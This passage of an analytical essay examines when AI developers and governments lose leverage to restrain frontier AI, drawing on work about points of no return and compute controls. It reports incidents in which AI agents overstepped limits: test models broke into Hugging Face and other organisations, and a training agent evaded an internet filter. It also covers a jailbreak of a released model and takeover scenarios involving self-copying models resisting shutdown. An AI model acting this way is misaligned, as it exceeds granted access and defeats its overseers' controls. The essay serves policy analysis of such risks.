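# Passing leverage over AI from developers to governments and international bodies before it is lost

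## What it means for an actor to lose leverage over AI

The companies that build advanced AI, national governments and international bodies can all change how it turns out. Leverage is an actor's ability to make such a change through something it could actually do. It is narrower than formal authority, because a government may hold a legal power that no minister would dare to use. Leverage also runs out. A window is the period in which an actor has a particular kind of leverage, and it can narrow over years, close within a week or reopen. The windows of a company, a government and a treaty body may close at different times.

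Suppose that a company can no longer change the outcome because its rivals will build whatever it declines to build, but a government can still bind them all by law. People who work on AI safety would then achieve little by persuading the company to hold back, and may achieve more by working with the government. But the company probably has things the government lacks, such as knowledge of what its models can do, staff able to judge them and tools for testing them. It should have passed these on while doing so could still make a difference. A handover is a deliberate transfer of information, authority, tools, staff or money from one human institution to another, so that the second can act when the first no longer can.

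"Handover" also has a more alarming use. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. A handover between human institutions is one way to avoid that.

### What each actor can do

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They decide which models to train and release, how well to guard them and what to tell outsiders about them.

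Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to produce a model, and AI chips are the specialised processors that do the calculating. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Peter Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer's decision to train or release a model therefore matters more than all but a few later decisions by anyone else.

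Governments can forbid a training run by law, seize a data centre by force, use export controls to stop chips or chip-making machines at the border, and refuse to buy from a company that will not accept their terms. International bodies have far less power of their own. They rely on agreed rules, inspection and shared evidence, all of which depend on what states will lend them. They are mainly valuable for verification, which lets one state check that another is keeping an agreement, for example by monitoring AI chips. Barnett cites as a precedent the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites although neither trusted the other.

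An actor can have a means of influencing AI and still be unable to change anything with it. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that without a global coordination mechanism, companies and governments would have to make difficult safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure, and that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) quotes and criticises this passage, and disputes the idea that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. Even if the critics are right about that, a company can halt its own training whenever it likes, but the halt may not change the outcome if its competitors carry on. In that case, the company controls its models but has very little leverage over AI.

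### The date that matters

In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people who make plans around AI should watch for the point of no return, the day on which the people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. This might come years before the day people tend to watch for, when AI systems hold political control, order people about and monopolise violence. He had career planning in mind, since a career plan that is slow to produce benefits may produce them too late if AI is going to take over soon.

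Kokotajlo gave three examples of how leverage could be lost. In the first, a developer has built an artificial general intelligence, a system that can pursue goals across most fields better than people can, and keeps it isolated. Nobody knows how to make its aims match human ones. Other groups will soon build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The machines may need years to conquer anything, but nobody can now stop them. In the second, no single system is very powerful, but many weak and narrow ones have spread through the economy. Capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and so much money depends on these systems that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI is even less capable. It is good at persuasion and little else, but persuasion tools have so damaged public reasoning that no government or AI project will take the risk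 seriously. Kokotajlo added that the community of people worried about AI might itself collapse, or become worse at seeking the truth.

The isolated-system case is the only one of the three in which technology ends the chance to act, because rivals will soon have the same technology. In the other two cases, people could still act because the switches work, but they no longer agree to or no longer see why they should.

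Kokotajlo credited the philosopher Toby Ord with much the same thought. Ord had said that attention belongs on the time when someone can still act, and gave the example of climate change, whose effects lag far behind their causes. The obvious signals may therefore mislead forecasters. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that the point of no return has a good chance of coming years before world output starts to accelerate, though it could also come years after. An official who waits for AI to show up in the growth figures may be too late to influence the outcome.

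The essay ends with the qualification that influence over the future might be lost gradually over several years, rather than all on one day, and that the loss might already have begun. This possibility deserves more room than the essay gives it.

### An actor, a means and a date

One critic, replying to *The date of AI Takeover*, objected that the essay treats the point of no return as a feature of the world, when it exists only relative to a class of interventions.

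The critic gave the example of a one-kilogram ball in free fall, which gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second. When it becomes too late to keep the ball from hitting the ground depends on what is available to stop it. Suppose there is a net that can hold any object with a momentum below X kilogram-metres per second. (The critic wrote of force, but the calculation works for momentum, which is mass times speed.) After t seconds the ball's momentum is 9.8t, so the net stops being useful at t = X/9.8. If X is 19.6, that happens after two seconds. A net twice as strong would work until four seconds, even though the ball falls in the same way. The critic said it would be odd to treat the point of no return as already settled and then use it to work out how strong a net to buy.

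The objection is sound, and it is the reason handovers make sense. A company's controls and a government's laws differ in strength, so one actor may be unable to stop a course of events that the other can still readily stop.

Kokotajlo agreed with most of this, but answered that he had tied the date to a "we", some group with a certain amount of influence to lose. The critic still objected that real influence depends on so many causes that probably no one could identify the moment it is lost. A pessimist, the critic argued, should place most of the loss in the past, some of it when OpenAI launched and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem. Kokotajlo replied that he counted from the influence people have now, so the date is when most of that is gone. Another participant defended the idea as useful, because people's influence will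 shrink well before any machine attacks them, and plans that assume otherwise will make no sense.

A point of no return is the date after which a given actor, with given means, can no longer significantly reduce the risk. For someone with a decision to make, a fairly simple remedy for the dispute is to state the actor and the means. "It will soon be too late to control AI" is hard to check or act on because it includes neither. "A developer can delay a dangerous capability by withholding its model until a rival releases an equal one" specifies who, how and until when, and an observer can watch for the rival's release. "A government can limit training through export controls on chip-making machines until another country makes its own" is equally specific.

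Much of the public argument doesn't specify who would lose leverage, which means of control they would lose, and when. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has warned that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, Common Dreams reported. He names an actor and a rough date but not the means, and a reporting law and a ban on training would probably not stop being viable at the same time. In the same week, Wang warned that humanity is nearing a point beyond which people could lose control, but did not name a more specific actor.

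Filling in the blanks lets two people who disagree find out whether they disagree about the actor, the means or the speed of events. The date remains imprecise because "significantly" is a matter of judgement and, as Barnett concedes, nobody knows how far chips can spread, or how capable a model can become, before restraint fails.

### Losses that last and losses that may not

Gabriel Alfour's *AI Timelines and Points of no return* (2025) distinguished two kinds of point of no return. A hard one comes when AI systems can prevent people from turning them off. A soft one comes when people could in theory turn the systems off but no longer have enough geopolitical will to do it, perhaps because the economy or the armed forces depend on them or people have become personally attached to them. Alfour thought the soft point was about as irrecoverable as the hard one and quite likely to come first.

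One reader asked in what sense there is no return, since the geopolitical will that is absent today may emerge and then vanish again. The reader suggested that China's leader might decide that the most advanced AI has to be stopped, order a secret study of how to do it, and bring the country into line behind him. In a democracy, an AI-driven collapse of the job market might get opponents of AI elected, although the reader admitted that a four-year electoral cycle is very long at the present pace. Alfour answered that he meant a situation so captured that no independent will to govern remains, which is worse than a passing lack of interest.

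Such capture is possible, but one unfavourable year in politics is not enough to prove it. In a small case from the same discussion, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying customers because the public liked it. Attachment to a product did reverse that shutdown, but the shutdown was one company's commercial decision, so its reversal is weak evidence of what a frightened legislature would do. Political will can also rise quickly. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that the world was nearing a turning point in AI, and announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international charter on keeping AI under human control. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* adds that the charter is so far a British proposal and binds nobody.

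Copying is different because a change of mind cannot undo it. Barnett explains that even an honest developer that deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove to a foreign government that it had done so, because ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves more along the way. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Once thousands of strangers have downloaded the weights, deleting every copy is no longer realistic. A published training method is just as hard to recall. Chips are a more hopeful case because they are physical objects made in a handful of factories, and inspectors can in principle find and count them. Barnett sorts fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI according to how reversible they are. All five that he rates almost impossible to reverse concern models or methods, which can be copied.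 He rates the political influence of AI companies and the refusal of states to accept inspection as reversible.

A government that loses the will to restrict AI soon begins to lose the means as well. While the will is absent, weights leak, methods improve and chips spread, so a government that recovers its resolve after three years may have fewer means than it had at the start. This is an argument for building the means before the will exists. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness in the Canadian Parliament called this an off-switch, meaning the technical, institutional and legal capability to impose strenuous restrictions on AI if the political will appears. The witness thought that neither the will nor the capability existed yet.

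Lead time, the time between starting to build a capacity and being able to use it, is usually longer for laws and treaties than the months that a new model may take. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, could make this mismatch much worse by reducing the time every actor has to act, all at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines that possibility. Its signatories include Hinton and senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they think that years of progress might shrink into months or less, and they want governments to have oversight, controls and emergency plans in place before that starts. Their reason, according to MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном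 «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), is that the chance to act may close once the acceleration begins. They also allow that limits on hardware, the difficulty of automating all of the work or diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent the acceleration.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and now a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, goes further in the lectures presented in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He argues that the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when doing so matters most. He would use leverage that exists today to gain time to develop leverage that does not exist yet.

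Lead time also sets the deadline for a handover, which can fall earlier than the giver expects. Suppose a government's opportunity to inspect developers will end in 30 months, and recruiting and equipping the inspectors takes 24. That work must begin within six months. Suppose also that it can't begin without a company's testing tools, and that the company plans to hand them over in a year, when it expects to lose its own leverage. The tools will arrive six months late, even though the company will have had leverage the whole time.

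## Judging how long AI developers can still change the outcome

A frontier developer controls its own models as long as it holds the weights and the computers that run them. Its leverage over the whole field is easier to lose because it depends on what rivals do.

How much a developer can change by pausing training depends mostly on its lead. Suppose a developer is five months ahead of its nearest competitor and pauses for two. The world's most capable model arrives two months later than it would have, and the developer resumes with a three-month lead. If it pauses for eight months, the competitor catches up after five, and the last three months delay only the developer. A pause by one developer therefore delays the frontier by the length of the pause or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter.

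This calculation assumes that the competitor keeps the same pace. The competitor might instead speed up because it sees a chance to win, or slow down because it shares the worry or was copying the leader.

### Competition

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, restated a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Anthropic reasoned that catastrophic risk depends on all developers together. If one paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to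 prepare for. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its frontier competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk and it cannot yet match them. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model. In April the company added that it might pause in other cases too, and it wrote in the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" in them.

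The promise to delay while in the lead follows the same logic as the calculation above and is reasonable, but it may never lead to a delay. Clear evidence about a rival's unreleased models is hard to get, and Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies. The change of policy is fairly weak evidence that a pause by one developer is useless, since a company that sells models has an interest in believing so.

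Employees of several rival companies made a similar argument in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement released on July 28. It had 1,134 signatories at release, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. They wrote that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down on its own, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

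The signatories agree less in their own comments. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. His preference makes sense only if developers still have some leverage over one another.

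Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the competition between AI labs to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company that sees its rival stop still gains by racing, so only an outside authority can help. But a company that fears losing control of its own systems may be happy to stop if the others do. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and in it one player's visible restraint can persuade another to stop. Pachocki wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. If other leaders agree with him, they mostly lack proof that their rivals have stopped.

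### Investors and stock-market listings

Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic's latest funding round valued it at $965 billion, and that on 1 June it announced it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A valuation of that size depends on sales of models that do not exist yet. A long pause in development would lower those expected sales and make it harder for the company to raise money for its next training run. After a listing, the share price would fall within minutes, and directors would have to explain the loss to shareholders who may never have heard of the risk behind the pause.

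This argument is based on incentives, not on a known case of investors blocking a pause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it, partly offsets investor pressure. Since April the Trust has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. But after consulting the Trust, the board can change the policy that grants these powers, and Anthropic revised it four times between February and July. Investors would probably accept a pause of a few weeks much more readily than one of a year, so financial pressure is likely to limit the length of pauses before it prevents them altogether.

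### Open-weight models and the spread of methods

A developer that withholds a model also has to consider open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind the best closed models.

Suppose one company's model develops a dangerous ability, the company withholds it, and no other closed developer matches it. An open model of similar general ability should appear after about four months, and the company can then no longer hold the ability back. If the company notices the danger only after ten weeks, it has about seven weeks left to act. A company acting alone therefore has roughly four months at most, and a closed rival could well catch up sooner.

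The limit is rough because Epoch's figure describes general ability, and open models may be much further behind, or hardly behind at all, in a particular skill. The lag between published models also leaves out any time the leader spent using its model privately before release. Withholding a model may itself lengthen the lag by preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on someone else's model's answers to a huge number of questions. Willison noted that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation while stating that it has never advocated a ban on open weights. Methods also spread through published research and staff who change jobs.

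Even a few months may be valuable if someone uses them well. Anthropic first restricted Mythos, its strongest model for finding and exploiting software flaws, to partners who would use it to secure critical software (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Four months is long enough to repair many flaws, but probably not to draft a law, pass it and hire people to enforce it.

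### State direction

A government can also override a developer's decisions about its model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of partners and Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later, a letter from the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect at once and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

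Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter, and his department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the rules behind it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

The order's legal basis was doubtful. The bureau used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet applied to foreigners of every nationality. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither establishes that using a model counts as exporting it. Releasing technology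 to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but a person who only queries a model never sees its weights or source code. The department might reply that foreign companies can distil a model from its answers. However, its rules on such releases exempt compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds.

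The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had used a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards, to make the model identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from anyone.

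The department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in Lutnick's letter, under which Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic fails to meet these commitments or circumstances change.

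Anthropic could still hold a model back while the suspension stopped it from releasing one, so the suspension doesn't show that a cautious developer has lost the ability to pause. It does show that Washington can overrule the company's decisions about its own models. A government that wanted faster development could also press developers to speed up. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after contract talks failed, as Ghaffary and Eastland reported, and the company is suing the Pentagon over it. In June the White House asked Anthropic's rival OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and OpenAI complied, so for a short time officials were restraining both companies.

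### The pauses of August and September 2026

The best evidence that developers can still act is that they have paused work after their own systems misbehaved. In July, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. OpenAI's explanation, as reported by The Decoder, was that the models had concluded the site might hold solutions to the test. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The company wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused deployment-focused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations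 and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run evaded a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), it stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It set no end date, and would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). By the first week of October, there was no sign that OpenAI had ended the September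 pause or reinstated the release.

Rivals did not visibly slow down in response to the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies' August pauses probably overlapped, but each company was dealing with its own failures. In September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. These releases are imperfect evidence because a company may launch a finished model while quietly slowing the training of the next.

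The pauses count against the claim that competition has already made restraint impossible, since OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays at the height of the race. They are much weaker evidence that the two companies have leverage over other developers. A two-week pause is about an eighth of the four-month lag of open models, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it resumed its largest run.

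### Signs to watch for

A rival's reaction to the next pause will be more informative than any policy document. If the rival postpones a comparable training run and cites the pause as a reason, developers have more leverage over one another than the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" feared, but they have less if it brings a release forward. Anthropic has made a narrow promise to delay a model if it has a significant lead. Another test is whether it declares such a lead and delays a model, or removes the promise.

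The open-model lag matters most when compared with the time needed for useful work, such as repairing the flaws that a new model can find. If those repairs take three months and the lag falls to two, withholding the model no longer protects the people making them. The listing papers are the documents for investors to read, especially any passage on who may order a pause and whether shareholders could challenge it. Another confidential letter from the Commerce Department would suggest that developers are losing control over releases case by case, whereas published rules would at least let them plan. The time OpenAI gained by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra will run out no later than when a competitor releases an equally capable model.

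## Judging how long governments can still restrain AI development

A government can restrict every developer in its territory, so its leverage does not depend on which company is ahead. That leverage lasts as long as officials can find the computers used to train dangerous models and are willing to restrict the owners of those computers. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett examines how governments could lose that ability or willingness.

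### The kind of restraint at stake

Barnett asks whether major governments could still restrict frontier development if they came to see its risks as unacceptable. He assumes a regime in which states ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute, gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track newly made chips so that they go only to monitored sites. States also restrict research that would weaken the limit, such as work on training one model across many separate clusters. Each state lets its rivals check that it is complying, because none is likely to hold back for long while it suspects another of cheating.

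People could keep using today's models under this regime, because Barnett assumes that none of them is "catastrophically dangerous". He uses that term for a model that could cause catastrophic harm, could substantially help build one that would, or could do either after modification. A model that is harmless in conversation but very good at AI research would therefore count. The regime has to act before such a model exists, because afterwards inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could run it as well as the large ones that could train it.

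### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett groups his 15 pathways under hardware, training thresholds, dangerous models and politics. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments cannot track existing chips; they cannot track new production | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
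| Training thresholds | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute | Developers train across many small clusters; limits on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one; its weights get out; a model that can run and copy itself without people gets out | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between the major powers change | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody will enforce the rules |

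Governments are still in a fairly strong position on hardware, since most AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centres. Barnett thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make advanced ones. He worries about the absolute number that go missing, because even a small share of a large stock could be enough for a secret training run.

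American export controls have already run into this problem. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, was accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling before the department put it on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026. A week earlier, the department had issued an interim rule to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, where inspectors may know the chips' location without knowing who is using them.

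Each of the three dangerous-model pathways is harder for governments to control than the last. A government can still watch a developer that trains a dangerous model and keeps it. Once the weights are public, it would have to watch anyone with a few chips. If the model can also obtain computing power, copy itself and resist shutdown, governments may have no proportionate response left. Barnett cites a RAND report that explored disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet. He doubts that even those measures would be certain to work, partly because some data centres have shielding.

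Investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, so a halt becomes more expensive each year. A war between the United States and China could end any talks about mutual inspection and give both sides a reason to speed up.

### How better algorithms defeat a limit on compute

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A compute limit that catches every dangerous training run today will start to miss some unless governments keep lowering it. Each time they lower it, they restrict more harmless work and have more small clusters to find.

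Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips for a few months, and that inspectors monitor every cluster of more than 100 chips. The compute required must fall a thousandfold before someone can train the model in the same time on an unmonitored cluster. If it falls by a factor of g each year, that takes ln(1,000)/ln(g) years, which is a little over six years if g is 3 and about 20 months if g is 60.

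Suppose a smuggler has assembled 1,000 chips that no inspector knows about. Those chips will be enough, without the smuggler buying more, once the compute required falls only a hundredfold. That fall takes about four years at the slow rate and less than 14 months at the fast one. Faster chips would shorten both periods, as would better distributed training, which lets many small clusters work on one model. Barnett thinks controls on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough.

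To slow this down, governments would have to restrict research as well as chips. Barnett expects they will need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. They could track the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier and interview them regularly about their work. But researchers might move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a state might not let foreign inspectors into its classified laboratories. If AI systems can do the research, interviewing people will achieve much less.

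### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

A government that fails to prevent a dangerous model might order the developer to delete it, but the developer could not prove to a rival state that it had done so. Barnett explains that even tamper-proof logs of the whole training process would not be enough, because someone might still have extracted the weights through a side-channel attack, which recovers data from physical traces such as a chip's power use. Such an attack would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider because the developer has the hardware. Someone may also have copied the weights before the inspectors arrived.

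Inspectors from a rival state can see that a chip has no power, but they cannot search every drive in the world for a terabyte of model weights. Barnett therefore thinks that training such a model should lead at least to monitoring of what the developer runs and continued surveillance for escaping weights. He accepts that even this may come too late.

### How far the argument reaches

The paper is about one demanding kind of restraint. Barnett says that comprehensive monitoring of training may not be directly useful to governments that rely on legal liability or on reports from companies. Such a government might lose track of many chips and still fine a developer or make it withdraw a product. The US government took Fable 5 off the market with a letter, without monitoring any chips. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same infrastructure as halting it. His argument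 is convincing where rival states need proof of one another's restraint, but much less so for rules that apply within one country.

Barnett works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, and he had already co-written a paper on the technical requirements for one. This background may affect how he counts costs, but it is no reason to reject his account of chips or weights. He calls the cost of acting now relatively small without estimating it, although his proposals include limits on selling AI chips directly to small buyers.

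The ratings are also his own judgements. He supports them with arguments but gives no scoring rule or survey of experts, so another informed reader might well rate several pathways differently. Nor do the ratings show how likely each loss is. For example, the release of an autonomous, catastrophically dangerous model may be almost impossible to reverse but still unlikely in the next few years.

Barnett concludes that governments should act early because they may not learn where the threshold for effective restraint was until they have crossed it. This is good advice for measures that impose little burden and prevent a permanent loss, such as recording where chips go. The argument is weaker for a highly burdensome ban, because the same uncertainty would justify the ban whether the threshold was five months or 20 years away.

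### A window that closes through diminishing returns

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) also argues that limits on compute will become less useful, but for a different reason. It compares a large company that spends more on training every year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000.

Their basic measure is loss, which describes how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They take the relation between loss L and training compute C from earlier research:

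L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Ten times as much compute removes only about 30% of the loss above 1.7, so each further improvement takes far more compute than the last.

Gundlach and colleagues assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, and that better algorithms make each unit of computing 2.8 times as effective. Both developers benefit from these trends. The large company also multiplies its spending by about 3.57 every year, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold annually, compared with about fourfold for the meek developer. At first the company moves further ahead. Later both models approach the floor, and the gap between them shrinks. It is widest at

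t = ln[ln(1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57) / ln(1.4 × 2.8)] / (0.155 × ln 3.57)

which comes to about 3.3 years after $1,000 was enough to train a leading model. With these figures, the gap in loss is about 0.20 at its widest, 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after 20. By the tenth year the company is spending more than 300,000 times as much as its competitor.

Gundlach and colleagues call the period in which large developers have a large advantage a "governance window". During this window, governments can aim their rules at a few organisations, and trusted developers can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. The same advantage also lets a small group accumulate power. Once the advantage is gone, restricting total compute may no longer stop frontier capabilities from spreading. Governments would have to monitor far more widely or regulate something else, such as data, algorithms or new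 research.

Barnett fears chips that governments cannot find. In the Gundlach model, governments lose the ability to restrain AI development even if they know where every large cluster is, because large clusters eventually give little advantage. Barnett wants governments to preserve the ability to stop frontier training, whereas Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a safe organisation might gain time for safety research by investing faster and extending its lead. They also see a benefit in cheap models that much of the world could use, although they warn that individuals might use them to design biological weapons.

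The Gundlach model cannot show when that danger begins, because it measures only how far one AI model is behind another. Two such models may be almost equal whether both can help make a weapon or neither can. A government that wants to prevent the harm needs to know when a cheap model becomes dangerous, however far ahead the leading model is.

The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models available at a fixed low price had rapidly caught up with the best models overall on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Their data on training were inconclusive, and the gap appeared to be constant or growing. They are also unsure whether their model of convergence holds for reinforcement learning or for training on AI-generated text. They add that a small advantage may decide who wins a contest. This exception is important for governments because attackers and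 defenders of computer networks are in such a contest.

The timing is uncertain even if the model is right. Its figure for algorithmic progress, 2.8, is just below the bottom of Barnett's range. If the true figure were 60, the gap would be widest after about 1.3 years instead of 3.3. The paper gives good reason to expect a lead based on spending to shrink over time, but not by any particular year.

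### Political will can return

Some of the political losses on Barnett's list are easier to reverse, and the US midterm elections of November 2026 partly reversed one. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They take control on 3 January 2027 and gain the power to subpoena witnesses and documents, as Hendrix and Jackson note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026). Their leaders have promised to investigate Nvidia and the Commerce Department's handling of chip exports.

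In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. These results show that AI now matters in elections. They don't show that most voters want to stop frontier training, because the poll asked about AI and data centres together and many people may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

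President Trump responded to that complaint on 3 December by signing a law that requires new data centres to have plans either to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or to build their own power sources. The law also speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects and makes them harder to block in court, as Neenan explains in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (2026). The law may therefore reduce public anger about data centres while helping companies build more of them.

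Trump can also veto AI legislation. If every member votes, overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. His administration has opposed even fairly modest rules from its own party. In February the White House told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill died in that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Supporting AI rules did not end the career of the bill's Republican author, who then unseated a sitting state senator in a primary.

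### What the federal bills would allow

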